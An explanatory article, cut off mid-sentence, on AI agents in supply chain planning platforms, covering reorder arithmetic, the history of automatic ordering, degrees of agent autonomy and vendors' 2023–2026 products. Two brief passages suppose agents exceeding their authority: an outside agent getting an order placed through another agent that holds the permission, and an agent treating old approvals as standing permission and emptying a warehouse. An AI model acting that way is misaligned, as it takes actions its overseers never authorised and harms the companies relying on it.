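# Autonomous and agentic AI in commercial supply chain planning platforms

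## Planning software, and what it means for it to act on its own

A supply chain planning platform is software that forecasts demand for a company's products and works out what the company should buy, make, store and ship to meet it. Retailers, manufacturers and distributors use these platforms. For most of their history, the platforms produced recommendations, and a planner read the proposed quantities, changed some of them and released the orders. From 2023 to 2026 the vendors added AI agents. An agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing steps and using other programs. A language model (an AI system that reads and writes ordinary text) usually chooses the steps. Some agents can place an order, move stock or reroute freight before any employee has looked at the decision. The older software could already do quite a lot without a person, which affects how new this ability is.

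### One product, from supplier to shelf

A supermarket chain might buy tomato sauce by the case, keep it in a regional warehouse and send it on to its shops. Every night the planning platform takes in the day's sales, updates the forecast and compares it with the stock in the warehouse and on its way there. It then proposes an order to the supplier. If a warehouse in the next region holds too much sauce, the platform may instead propose rebalancing, which means moving stock between the company's own sites.

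The older name for this software is "advanced planning system". *Supply Chain Systems II*, a set of course slides from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, describes its main use as decision support. The slides list its usual functions, which range from warehouse network design through demand and production planning to distribution and transport. The transport module handles day-to-day matters such as routes and vehicle loading, according to the survey *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025).

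Most of the inputs come from another program, the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which records the company's orders, stock and accounts. For most companies this is the system of record, the database whose entries the company treats as binding. A quantity in the planning platform is only a proposal, and the next night's run may replace it. Once that quantity is entered in the system of record as a purchase order, the supplier starts to fill it and the accounts department expects an invoice. Microsoft's documentation page *Firm planned orders* describes how the planning run produces "planned orders", which become real purchase, transfer or production orders only when a person or a scheduled job "firms" them.

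Execution systems then turn the order into physical work. A transport management system chooses a carrier and offers it the load. If the carrier declines, the software can work down a list of others and finally offer the load on the open market. A warehouse management system directs the unloading, the storage and later the picking of cases for each shop. The MIT slides distinguish the warehouse system, which keeps track of the pallet of sauce, from the software that sets stock levels, which determines whether the company should buy another pallet. The division between planning and execution is less clear in commercial practice, since a company can buy them as parts of its ERP suite or as separate products.

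### The order-up-to rule

Replenishment means ordering goods to restore stock to a target level. A standard way to do it is the order-up-to rule, also called a base-stock policy, and the arithmetic fits on one line. Willems (2001), in *Inventory Basics*, a teaching note, gives the target as:

target = μ × (L + r) + z × σ × √(L + r)

Here μ is mean demand per day and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how much demand on a typical day differs from the mean. L is the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods. r is the review period, the number of days between chances to order, and z is a safety factor the company chooses.

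The two periods are added together because an order placed today arrives after L days and the next one arrives only after L + r days, so the stock on hand and on order today has to last until then. The square root comes from assuming that each day's demand is independent of the others. Busy and quiet days then partly cancel out, so uncertainty about total demand grows more slowly than the total itself.

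Suppose the warehouse ships 100 cases of sauce a day with a standard deviation of 20, the lead time is 7 days, the platform reviews stock daily and z is 1.65. The period to cover is 8 days. Mean demand over those 8 days is 800 cases and the safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × √8, or about 93 cases, so the target is about 893 cases.

The rule compares this target with the inventory position. *Inventory Management*, an MIT lecture (Caplice, 2006), defines that position as stock on hand plus stock on order, minus what the company already owes or has committed to customers. With 450 cases in the warehouse, 200 on order and 50 owed to shops, the position is 600, so the rule orders 293 to reach the target of 893. If the shops take 120 cases the next day, the position falls to 773 and the rule orders 120. It continues to replace what the shops take until someone changes one of the inputs.

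A z of about 1.65 gives a 95% chance of getting through an order cycle without running out. Raising that to 99.9% takes a z of 3 and a safety stock of 170 cases, nearly double the amount needed for 95%. Choosing the level is a business judgement that a person makes long before any order goes out.

Willems assumes steady demand and a known, constant lead time. Supermarket demand routinely violates the first assumption. Cachon and Fisher (1997), in *Campbell Soup's Continuous Replenishment Program*, studied a year of shipments from the warehouses of four retailers and found that in 54% of promotions demand rose more than 15 standard deviations above the daily median. A safety factor of 1.65 cannot cover such an increase. Demand in the days before a promotion was also a poor predictor of its size, so the retailers had to tell Campbell about each one in advance.

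Even so, researchers still compare newer methods with this rule. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests language models against a version of it that caps each order at about one period's demand plus a margin. Under such a cap, the order for 293 cases would probably be split into smaller orders over several days.

### Automatic ordering before AI agents

Rules of this kind long predate modern machine learning, as *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out, and so does running them on a computer. IBM's *Inventory Control and Material Accounting* (1961), a manual first copyrighted in 1955, has a chapter called "The Automatic Reorder System". IBM's *IMPACT* (1962) described a complete program for distributors, some of whom stocked more than 100,000 different items. After each withdrawal from stock, the computer checked whether the item had fallen to its order point. If it had, the program looked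 up a precalculated order quantity and sent it to the buyer for approval.

Soon a buyer no longer had to approve every order. The supermarket checkout system that IBM introduced in 1973 logged the sale of every barcoded product and, when linked to a mainframe, reordered stock automatically, according to IBM's *Retail and point-of-sale systems*. Automatic reordering extended to suppliers in the 1980s, when Procter & Gamble began shipping nappies to retailers based on the retailers' own stock data, with no order from their staff. The date of the first trial is uncertain. CIO's *It All Began with Drayer* dates the prototype, with the St Louis grocer Schnucks, to 1980, while *Procter & Gamble*, a Harvard Business School case (Clark, 1995), dates the first test with a grocery chain to 1985. According to Clark, the company was placing orders automatically for a large mass-merchandise chain by April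 1988, and by July 1994 more than 26% of its sales volume was ordered this way, through 47 customers.

Campbell Soup's early tests with four retailers halved the stock in the retailers' warehouses while service rose from 98.7% to 99.5%. Cachon and Fisher then simulated better ordering rules on the company's data, which cut stock by 66% from the retailers' original level. They concluded that the retailers could have achieved these savings without handing the ordering decision to the supplier. On their evidence, the gain came much more from the rules than from who placed the order.

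Clark's case also reports that Procter & Gamble's costs rose when it moved other customers to electronic ordering. Sales and customer service staff had been catching faulty orders and adjusting them by hand, though no description of the process mentioned this work. Once orders arrived directly from the retailers' computers, nobody checked them first, and most electronic orders then needed manual rework and rekeying.

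Current products offer the same kind of automation through settings that don't require AI. In Microsoft's software, a company can set the planning run to turn every planned order within a chosen number of days into a real order, or schedule a job that does the same for all planned orders matching a filter. Microsoft warns in its documentation that careless use of the filter can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders".

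### What agents add

Suppose the sauce supplier emails to say that a shortage of glass jars will delay deliveries by ten days. The order-up-to rule keeps using a lead time of 7 because it takes that number from a database field and can't interpret the email's text. Someone has to read the email, work out which products it affects, and either change the field or decide that a different response would be better.

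An agent can take on that whole job. It can read the email, find the open purchase orders for the sauce, check whether another region has stock to spare, compare the cost of a transfer with the cost of buying from a second supplier, and then enter the transfer and book the truck. Nobody wrote down this sequence beforehand, and the agent would have taken different steps if the other region had also been short.

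*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, by Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), places the break with earlier technology at about this point. Researchers had been building software agents for supply chains for decades, but most depended on structured data, handwritten decision rules and fixed communication protocols. Newer agents interpret ordinary language, break a broad objective into tasks and revise the plan while carrying it out. In *Agentic AI in supply chain management*, Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting agents, describes the change as a shift from automating tasks to delegating outcomes, and highlights agents that work across several systems to solve a single problem.

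This reach makes the agent's work harder to check. A planner who doubts the figure of 293 can redo the sum in a minute, but to check the response to the email, the planner has to know what the agent read, which alternatives it considered and what it changed in three different systems.

### Four degrees of authority

A company has to decide how much the software may do before a person steps in, whether the software uses a formula or a language model. Most arrangements fall into one of four degrees of autonomy, and the order for 293 cases shows how they differ.

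| Degree of authority | What the software does with the order | If nobody looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Displays the quantity; a planner enters the order | No order goes out |
| Act after approval | Prepares the order and holds it until a planner approves | No order goes out |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the order and sends it at a deadline, say noon, unless a planner stops it | The order goes out at noon |
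| Act and report | Sends the order at once and logs it for later review | The order has already gone |

The big step is from requiring a planner's approval to allowing only a veto, because orders that a busy planner doesn't review then go out instead of waiting. An autonomous action is a change to a system of record that no person approved beforehand. This includes an order that goes out because nobody objected, whether the planner read it and agreed or never saw it.

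*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined those levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They argued that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and approving orders is a different job from calculating them. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent makes ordinary decisions alone and asks for consent only in specified risky ones, so this level does not match any single row of the table. For example, a chain might let the agent send sauce orders below 500 cases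 but require it to hold larger ones for a planner. The limit of 500 is a guardrail, a fixed rule that blocks an agent's action or sends it to a person. An order that the guardrail sends to the planner is called an exception.

One platform can therefore work at all four degrees at the same time. Inventory managers have long sorted products in a similar way. In his lecture, Caplice reserves the most managerial attention for the few high-impact items and gives the middle group automated control, with people handling the exceptions.

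Trumpler and colleagues separate the decisions an agent is permitted to make from how independently it makes them in practice, and the two can differ. A planner who approves four hundred orders in ten minutes satisfies a rule requiring human approval but has probably reviewed very few of them. Vendors call a plan or decision "touchless" if no person changed it. An order stops being touchless when the planner overrides it, for example by raising the quantity from 293 to 350. If the planner reads 293 and approves it, the order is touchless but not autonomous.

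### Automated, autonomous and agentic

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A nightly forecast and the order-up-to calculation both meet that definition, even if a planner approves every order.

The literature disagrees on what "autonomous" means. According to *Autonomous Systems* (2018), a thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because it applies a fixed controller to fixed goals. By that test, the order-up-to rule is not autonomous either, no matter how many orders it sends. Feng and colleagues instead define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision, which they consider highly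 autonomous. Their definition is more useful for questions of oversight, because a supplier who receives a mistaken order for 2,930 cases will ship it whether a formula or a language model sent it.

"Agentic" means that the software chose its steps while it was running. Software can be agentic without acting autonomously, and vice versa. The supermarket system of 1973 acted autonomously when it reordered without a buyer, but it was not agentic. An agent that reads the supplier's email, works out a response and then waits for a planner's consent is agentic but takes no autonomous action. Neither word implies full autonomy, the ability to perform all tasks without oversight or control, which no AI agent in operation yet has, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

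Loose use of these words makes statements about the industry hard to compare. *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* (McDaniel, 2026) reports from two conferences held by the research firm Gartner that supply chain executives had used machine learning in their processes for at least a decade, but that "very little" of their work was autonomous. Some retailers have let computers reorder stock since the 1970s, but the executives were probably not counting those orders as autonomous work.

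## How an agent turns a signal into an order, a stock transfer or a new freight route

The supplier's email about glass jars passes through several programs before it changes an order. A language model can interpret the email, but in most commercial designs other software forecasts demand, calculates the quantity and enters the order. Blue Yonder, which sells planning and execution software to retailers, manufacturers and logistics companies, calls the sequence See, Analyze, Decide, Act. Its chief executive, Duncan Angove, told theCUBE, a technology interview channel whose coverage Blue Yonder sponsors, that the company adapted the sequence from a loop devised by Colonel John Boyd. Boyd used the loop to explain why some fighter pilots won dogfights against others in the same aircraft.

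### The components

| Component | What it does | In the sauce example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | Estimates future demand or arrival times from past data | Expects the shops to take 100 cases a day |
| Optimiser | Searches for the best quantity or allocation within fixed limits | Compares a transfer with a purchase from a second supplier |
| Language model | Interprets text, picks the next step and calls other programs | Finds the ten-day delay in the email |
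| Knowledge graph | Stores how products, sites, orders and customers relate to one another | Links the email to the open purchase orders for sauce |
| Orchestrator | Assigns parts of a job to specialised agents and combines their results | Gets the price of a truck from a logistics agent |
| Write connection | Enters the decision in the system of record or an execution system | Creates the transfer order |

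These parts differ a lot in age. Chris Burchett, Blue Yonder's head of generative AI, told theCUBE in May 2025 that the company had used optimisers since the 1990s and large-scale machine learning forecasts for about a dozen years. Language models, which can also write and run code, are the recent addition.

The difference in age matters when interpreting vendors' figures. Blue Yonder's *Architecting the agentic supply chain* cites 25 billion AI predictions a day as proof that the agentic approach already works at scale. Burchett gives an earlier figure of 20 billion and attributes the predictions to the machine learning models. The predictions are mostly forecasts, so their number doesn't show how many decisions agents have carried out.

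### From See to Act

In the See step, the software collects data on demand, stock, transport capacity, lead times and disruptions, along with the company's current policies. Most of this arrives as numbers, which the forecasting model can use directly, but a language model must first turn an email into a structured event, such as a ten-day delay to the delivery date on a particular purchase order. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview* describes an agent that monitors vendors' messages, separates purchase order confirmations from change requests, and identifies which fields a vendor wants to change. The agent cancels the order in response to one category of email, while emails of unclear intent stay in the queue for a person, according to Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*.

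A common failure at this step is "phantom inventory", Blue Yonder's term for stock that exists in the records but not on the shelf. If 60 of the warehouse's 450 cases of sauce are broken and nobody has recorded it, every later step can work correctly and still produce a wrong order.

In the Analyze step, the agent works out what the event affects, relying heavily on the knowledge graph. In Burchett's example, the graph links a shipment to its customer, its items, and their warehouse locations and weight. An agent can follow such links from the late purchase order to the shops that will run short, rerun the forecast and return a diagnosis with several scenarios. Microsoft's agent reduces its result to one of two labels, "Has impact" or "No impact".

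The graph is only as complete as the company's records. Burchett says some of its content has to come from people, including the consultants who installed the system. If nobody recorded that the sauce is part of next week's pasta promotion, the analysis will miss the promotion. Relying on the language model for most of the analysis creates a different weakness. In *Davos Insights*, an article from the rival vendor o9, Rao describes agents that give a plausible explanation for a forecast error or a late supplier but can't connect it to the plan and assumptions in force at the time.

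The Decide step turns the scenarios into one action with a quantity and a date. Blue Yonder assigns this step to a mix of optimisation and "AI-driven policy logic", which weighs cost, service, margin and capacity. An optimiser improves only what its objective includes, so it can choose a bad action even when its arithmetic is correct. Angove estimates that freight makes up 75% of the combined cost of warehousing and transport, yet warehouses often measure themselves on labour. An optimiser given the warehouse's targets would reduce warehousing costs but could easily raise freight costs.

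In the Act step, the agent uses the write connection to place the order, move the stock or change the warehouse work plan. Some of these changes can succeed while others fail. For example, the transfer order may go through while the truck booking doesn't, so the pallets stay on the dock while the planning platform counts them as in transit.

Blue Yonder's descriptions differ on whether a person approves a decision before the software acts. *Architecting the agentic supply chain* describes software that acts directly instead of giving someone a recommendation to review, and *Enterprise Agentic AI for Supply Chain* promises action "without human-in-the-loop latency". Burchett, however, places human approval between Decide and Act, and Blue Yonder (2025), the announcement of its first five agents, also mentions human approval. The loop fits any of the four degrees of authority, from recommending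 an order to sending it without anyone seeing it first, so a customer has to check the settings to know which one applies.

### Why it matters what sets the quantity

A vendor can let the language model choose the order quantity or have it call an optimiser. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* compares these approaches on 1,320 simulated cases, 600 of which use sales data from the clothing chain H&M. The score is profit as a share of what a company would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over. The main results use Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model.

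| What sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| The capped order-up-to rule alone | 0.445 |
| The language model alone | 0.494 |
| The rule, with inputs that the language model estimates | 0.501 |
| The language model, after seeing the rule's proposal | 0.538 |

The best arrangement depended on the lead time. When lead times were fixed, the rule did best with inputs from the language model. The model detected rising demand or the start of the swimwear season, and the rule tracked goods already on order. When lead times were random and a quarter of orders never arrived, the rule alone fell to 0.154 because it could not detect a lost order. The language model scored 0.353 alone and 0.385 when it was given the rule's proposal.

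Costs also had little effect on the language model's orders. A company should hold more stock when a lost sale is expensive compared with storage. When the researchers raised the profit margin from one to 19 times the storage cost per period, the rule had stock left over in 60% of periods, up from 47%, but the language model's share rose only from 74% to 76%. A planner who changed the cost settings would therefore see almost no effect on orders if the language model chose the quantities.

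Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, tested whether language models struggle with inventory decisions because of the information or the calculation. Their language model questioned a simulated shop owner, filled in a table of parameters and passed it to an optimiser. Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o talked to the owner and made the ordering decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the exact parameters brought no significant improvement, so its problem was the calculation. GPT-4o is now an old model and the gap has probably narrowed, but a company that already owns a working optimiser gains little by having a language model do the calculation.

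Newer models can also write the calculation. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), a language model gets an hour of computing time to write a general ordering program, which then sets each quantity without calling the model again. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026), the model proposes the form of the ordering rule and a solver finds the best numbers for it. A version without the solver did substantially worse. The best rules combined familiar elements, such as order caps and thresholds, that a planner can still read and check. A fixed rule also gives the same answer each time it receives the same inputs. For part of its study, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* ran the rule once per case but the language model agent 100 times, to average out the variation in the agent's answers.

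An optimiser will calculate the wrong order if a language model gives it the wrong input. If the agent reads the email correctly, it adds ten days to the lead time for sauce, raising it from 7 days to 17. The order-up-to target becomes about 1,940 cases, and the order is 1,340. If the agent takes "ten days" to be the new lead time, the target is about 1,209 and the order is 609. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will approve either order.

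Optimisers also lack information that people have. NVIDIA's *From Wafer-Out to First Token* describes how the chipmaker uses an optimiser every week to allocate scarce parts to its manufacturing sites. When the company compared past allocations with actual outcomes, it found that its planners had made better allocations than the optimiser because they also used supplier emails, weather forecasts and notes from calls. NVIDIA then trained a language model on the planners' decisions. The model now recommends an allocation, and a planner makes the final decision.

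The trained model scored 86.7% on NVIDIA's test of allocation decisions, up from 17.5% before training. But planners cut allocations far more often than they raise them, so a model can score well by recommending cuts. With each type of decision weighted equally, it scored 58.6%, which is a good reason to keep the planner in charge of the rarer decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* offers some support for this. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who made the final decision after reading the language model's advice scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the agent alone.

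In Rao's design for o9, the language model interprets the question and explains the answer, each about 10% of the work, while the knowledge graph and its calculation tools do the remaining 80%. These percentages are intended rather than measured. Blue Yonder keeps its optimisers too, but is also training small language models for frequent warehouse decisions, such as what to do when stock falls short of orders, according to its announcement of the project.

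### A replenishment order

Blue Yonder advertises its agents' actions as "logged and reversible". A log makes it possible to restore a database entry, but whether anyone can reverse the physical result depends on how far the goods have moved.

On an ordinary night, the system can order sauce without a language model. The forecasting model and the optimiser calculate the usual order of 293 cases, and because this is below the guardrail of 500, the write connection creates the purchase order. Blue Yonder (2026) describes a product like this, where users set the rules and the software generates purchase orders that balance supplier choice, carrying costs and limits in the network.

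Handling the glass shortage involves the language model. According to Microsoft's instructions for reviewers, the purchaser sees the supplier's email next to the current record and the proposed change, and can apply the change directly to the purchase order. If the change has no impact, the purchaser can accept it. If it does, the purchaser can go back to the supplier, accept the delay anyway or cancel the order.

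Cancelling an order costs almost nothing before it goes to the supplier. After that, the supplier has to agree, and the cost of cancelling depends on the contract and on whether packing or production has started. Once the goods are on the road, the chain will usually have to take them. Suppose no guardrail had caught an order for 2,930 cases instead of 293. The 2,637 extra cases equal about 26 days of sales, and the order-up-to rule would order nothing more until the shops had used them up. Jars of sauce would take up storage space and tie up cash, but if the order were for fresh milk, the chain would have to throw most of it away.

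An agent can also affect a supplier before changing any order. According to Microsoft's overview of the feature, its agent writes emails asking vendors to confirm an order or explain a delay, and can send them immediately or save them as drafts for review. Reviewing drafts lets a planner delete a mistaken email that a supplier might otherwise act on before anyone corrects it.

### A transfer between two warehouses

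The supplier is running late, so a larger purchase won't prevent empty shelves. The warehouse has 400 cases of sauce not already committed to shops, enough for four days, and a new order will take 17 days to arrive. The agent has to find sauce elsewhere in the company.

Rao works through a similar case. A company planned to hold 4.2 weeks of supply across a region but ended the month with 6.8 weeks in one distribution centre while another ran out. Service fell to 93% against a target of 98%. The language model first turns a manager's question about the imbalance into a query that specifies the products, sites, dates and plan version. The knowledge graph supplies the plan, the actual stock and the earlier allocation decisions. The agent then tests whether demand, supply or the company's own policy caused the imbalance, and repeats the analysis as new evidence comes in. If a transfer is the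 best remedy, the software still has to check who has the authority to release the stock.

Companies have traditionally decided in advance whether a product moves by "push", ahead of demand, or by "pull", when a site needs more. Newer software can make that choice for each movement of stock, according to an interview in SiliconANGLE (2025). This gives an agent more ways to respond but also creates more decisions for someone to check.

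To carry out the sauce transfer, the agent has to create a transfer order in the ERP system, a picking task in the warehouse system and a truck booking in the transport system. Until the truck leaves, workers can put the pallets back on the shelves, and the chain loses some labour and perhaps a cancellation fee. After that, bringing the sauce back means paying for a second trip. If the drive takes two days, the sauce is off sale at both warehouses for at least four days. It will often be cheaper to leave the sauce where it arrives and adjust the next few orders.

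### A shipment rerouted after a port delay

Suppose the chain also imports sauce by sea, and a strike closes the terminal where the container is due. The carrier sends an updated arrival date, and the agent works out which shops will run out before then. The optimiser compares waiting with unloading at another port and sending the container on by road. In Blue Yonder's 2025 description, one agent recommends the route change, while another can automatically assign carriers and reschedule appointments.

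The carrier has to accept the new destination, so the company can't complete this action by changing its own records. Hapag-Lloyd's *Change of Destination Procedures* require the customer to send a separate request to the booking team. Changing the port in the online shipping form doesn't change the cargo's route. An agent that updated only the form would leave the chain with a truck at one port and its container at another.

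Requests to reroute freight also have a deadline. DHL's German price list allows a change of destination only where feasible and at least four days before arrival. The American carrier Trailer Bridge asks for 48 hours' notice, diverts only whole shipments and accepts no responsibility if the attempt fails. A planner could miss either deadline if an alert waits over a long weekend for approval, which is probably the best argument for letting an agent reroute freight on its own.

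Carriers charge a modest basic fee per bill of lading, the document for a shipment of one or more containers, to change its destination. For destinations outside the US, Canada and Puerto Rico, COSCO Shipping's *Change of Destination (COD) Surcharge Adjustment* (2025) sets the fee at $350, or $500 if the carrier has to rearrange containers on the ship. The shipping line ONE raised its fee from $400 to $550 in April 2026 and bills any rearranging separately, according to its *Notice of Surcharge Update*. If the strike ends the next day, the chain can ask to change the destination back, presumably for a second fee.

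Once the deadline has passed and the container has been unloaded at the wrong port, the company faces costs larger than the fee. BIFA (2026), the magazine of the British International Freight Association, reports that when carriers diverted ships, customers owed a surcharge per container plus handling, storage and rerouting fees, and carried the risk for the cargo from the moment it was unloaded. A company that chose the wrong port itself would pay much the same for handling and onward transport.

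Changes on land can be much easier to reverse. Maersk (2025) dropped its $200 fee for moving a door delivery to a different city, though it still charges for changing the location of a container yard pickup or delivery. A single rule that lets an agent "change routes" would therefore cover some actions nearly free to undo and others that nobody can undo.

### What memory adds

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's memory must be stored outside the model or added to it through further training. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the agent can write short notes to itself, for example that the real lead time is three periods instead of the promised one. It sees these notes before the next order and can change or delete them. o9's knowledge graph stores past decisions with their reasons, assumptions and results. Burchett expects Blue Yonder's agents to keep some memories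 in the company's data, some in a searchable store and some in the trained model itself.

Memory lets an agent learn that a supplier always delivers late, but it can also preserve a mistake. The language models in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* sometimes mistook random variation for a lasting change in demand. If an agent records such a mistake as a fact, the error may affect every order until the record is removed. o9's design also turns repeated patterns into rules, so a wrong diagnosis made several times could become a rule the company follows.

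Duan and colleagues warn that an agent that relies on a long conversation for its memory can forget a limit the user mentioned earlier or invent a value the user never gave. They use a table in which every parameter starts as "undefined", and the agent has to fill in all of them before the solver runs. NVIDIA takes a similar precaution with training. Its system stores every override by a planner, but the model never retrains itself while in use.

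Memory can also change how much authority an agent has. Burchett expects that planners who come to trust an agent will eventually tell it to "always answer that way". The German software company SAP describes a final stage in which the agent has learned a user's responses and acts on its own. But an agent may keep acting on past approvals after the conditions that made them sensible have changed. Suppose a planner approves ten transfers of sauce in spring, when the sending warehouse has plenty. If the agent treats those approvals as permission for the summer, it may empty a warehouse that now needs its stock.

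### Agents that call other agents

Specialised agents can bring in considerations that a single department would miss. In Angove's example, a transport agent contributes to a warehouse decision by reporting that expediting an order would raise freight costs. Without such exchanges, Angove warns, a company could replace a department that looks only at its own costs with an "agentic silo" that does the same.

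Two standards make it easier to connect agents from different vendors. The Model Context Protocol gives an agent a common way to find and use tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find each other and pass on tasks. SAP (2026) plans to use Agent2Agent to let other companies' agents call its own and act within a customer's business processes. An outside agent without permission to place orders might then get an order placed by sending the request to an agent that has permission, unless the receiving system checks where the request came from.

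According to Burchett, these protocols don't ensure that two agents use a word in the same way. If one agent requests 293 cases but sends only the number, and the other treats it as pallets of 60 cases, the supplier receives an order for 17,580 cases. A shared knowledge graph can prevent this by storing the unit with the number. It helps less when the second agent belongs to another company and uses different definitions.

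Two agents can also respond to the same shortage without coordinating. One arranges a transfer of sauce while another buys the same amount from a second supplier, because neither has yet read the other's entry. The inventory position includes stock on order, so it should reveal the duplicate, but only if both agents read an up-to-date record before they act. Each agent's log, read on its own, would show a reasonable response to a real shortage.

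When theCUBE's interviewer asked how Blue Yonder would avoid "automated finger-pointing" after a mistake, Angove said the company records the whole flow of a decision, which is much harder to do across separate products. Blue Yonder has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a single platform, but the difficulty is real. Angove estimates that companies run 28 different supply chain products on average, so someone investigating a bad order may have to piece together what happened from several products' logs.

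## What the major platforms sell, from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, vendors of planning platforms changed their main selling point from chat assistants to agents, and then to autonomous operation. The software's authority to act grew more slowly than the vendors' claims about it. In products with published step-by-step instructions, a planner usually still has to accept a recommendation, or at least start the process, before an order goes out.

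### Assistants, agents and "autonomous" products

The first products built on language models mostly answered questions. SAP introduced its assistant, Joule, in September 2023, and by 2024 Blue Yonder had one called Orchestrator. In Integrated Business Planning, SAP's planning platform, Joule can answer questions from the help pages, find the right screen, check master data (standing records such as lead times) for errors, and run and monitor jobs, according to SAP's support note *IBP*. A planner who had just heard about the shortage of glass jars could ask Joule where to change the lead time for sauce, but would still have to read the supplier's email, work out the new figure and enter it.

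In 2025 the vendors began to sell named agents for specific jobs. Blue Yonder announced five in May. In June o9 made its agents "generally available", meaning that any customer could use them. Features in "early access" or "limited availability" go only to selected customers. Oracle sells planning software alongside its ERP system. Its *Supply Chain & Manufacturing features with AI* lists an agent that processes messages between businesses under 25C, the third quarterly update of 2025, and agents for planners' notes and inventory tasks under the next two updates. By October Oracle (2025) was promoting agents for planning, order fulfilment and logistics, and the Canadian planning company Kinaxis had released its Maestro Agents.

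The word "autonomous" became prominent in 2026. In March, o9 announced APEX, whose name comes from "Agile, Adaptive, Autonomous Planning and Execution". The same month, Oracle released 22 "agentic applications" for finance, human resources, supply chains and customer service, each combining several agents in a single workspace. It released 12 more in April for finance and supply chains, which Oracle (2026) claimed could "make and execute decisions". In May, SAP announced a range called Autonomous Supply Chain Management.

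The number of agents a vendor advertises is a poor guide to what its software can do. Oracle's *Autonomous AI Powered Supply Chain*, a marketing brief, cites more than 100, SAP promises more than 60, and Blue Yonder began with five. But a single Blue Yonder agent covers order confirmations, stock shortages, carrier assignments, arrival times and appointments, which another vendor could easily sell as five agents.

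### What the vendors say about the planner's role

Blue Yonder makes the boldest claim, promising action "without human-in-the-loop latency". On the same product page, it divides the market into three tiers: agents for simple rule-based tasks, agents that find answers in documents, and autonomous agents that weigh trade-offs and carry out the decision. It places all its own agents in the top tier.

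The same page describes the agents much more modestly further down. In the Chinese-language edition, these claims appear in English above a Chinese description of the agents' work in warehouses, planning, transport and shops. According to the Chinese text, the agents offer guidance and recommendations and send proposed solutions to planners, who can receive them on their phones.

Blue Yonder's May 2025 announcement mentions human approval and describes each agent in more detail. The Inventory Ops Agent looks for mismatches between supply and demand, diagnoses the cause and recommends a remedy, such as another supplier or a faster delivery. The Logistics Ops Agent recommends route changes but can automate changes to delivery appointments. The Warehouse Ops Agent moves workers between tasks as priorities change. As described, the Network Ops Agent has the broadest authority, since it can automate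 order confirmations, carrier assignments and the resolution of stock shortages. For the sauce delay, the Inventory Ops Agent would suggest a second supplier, while the Network Ops Agent might resolve the shortage itself. Blue Yonder doesn't specify in the announcement which agent would handle the case.

The Shelf Ops Agent is the oddest of the five because Blue Yonder has described it as doing two completely different jobs. In 2025 the company said it edited planograms, the diagrams that show where each product goes on a shop's shelves. A planner could ask it in ordinary language to swap one product for another across many diagrams. On the product page, Blue Yonder says the agent traces disruptions through bills of materials, the lists of parts that go into a product, and triggers actions in warehouse and transport systems. It seems more likely that Blue Yonder has applied one description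 to its whole range than that the agent's job has changed since 2025.

Blue Yonder's 2026 conference included a programme for training its own supply chain models and a plan to automate much of the work of installing its products. Nucleus Research, an analyst firm, argues in *Blue Yonder ICON 2026 updates and announcements* (2026) that the value of these investments depends less on the technology's maturity than on whether customers redesign their work around autonomous execution or just add agents to existing processes. In a chain that only adds agents, an agent might work out how to resolve the sauce shortage in a minute, but the transfer could still wait until Monday for a manager's approval.

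Kinaxis uses nearly the opposite slogan. In the text of its October 2025 announcement, it describes Maestro Agents as planning "with you, not for you", but the headline is "with you, not just for you", which allows for agents that also plan on a user's behalf. The functions Kinaxis lists are closer to the wording in the text. The agents analyse live data, flag problems, recommend the next action and automate routine reports. According to its product page, each suggestion comes with an explanation of its trigger, assumptions and trade-offs. This puts the agents at Recommend, the lowest of the four degrees of authority.

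Kinaxis (2026) announced in February that customers could use Maestro Agent Studio to build agents without writing code. These agents can start the rule-based automated workflows that Kinaxis already sold. An agent that only recommends a stock transfer could therefore cause one if the customer had connected it to a workflow that creates transfer orders without human approval. Kinaxis promises human oversight for these agents but doesn't specify which actions need approval. Its examples are cautious. One agent looks for extra sales opportunities in forecasts and suggests better forecasting methods, while another works out how delays in demand would affect production and distribution.

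SAP takes a middle position. Dominik Metzger, who runs its supply chain business, says three times in an article that people stay "firmly in control" (SAP, 2026). In his account, people set goals and priorities, "assistants" coordinate the work across departments, and agents carry it out within guardrails. He also expects the software to resolve problems "without manual intervention at every step".

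People can control the goals however much authority the software has to act. Suppose a supermarket chain chose a 95% service level for sauce and never looked at another order. It would be in control in Metzger's sense because a person set the goal, even though the software acted alone every night. SAP's earlier announcements suggest that the software's authority varies with the task. SAP (2025) described agents that already scheduled service orders autonomously. Half a year later, SAP (2026) introduced an agent that checks whether a factory order is ready to release, identifies missing materials and suggests workarounds, but leaves the decision to a planner.

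Customers can't tell from any of these slogans whether an order for 293 cases would go out automatically. Product documentation is more useful because it has to specify which button the planner presses.

### What the instructions show

Oracle publishes detailed instructions for its agents, including the Inventory Planning Command Center, which it also advertises heavily. Oracle (2026) released this application and three others in June, promising that they "move beyond assistance to execution". According to the announcement, they can advance routine work autonomously within guardrails.

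Oracle's *AI Agentic App*, the instructions for the same product, describes a process with a person at almost every stage:

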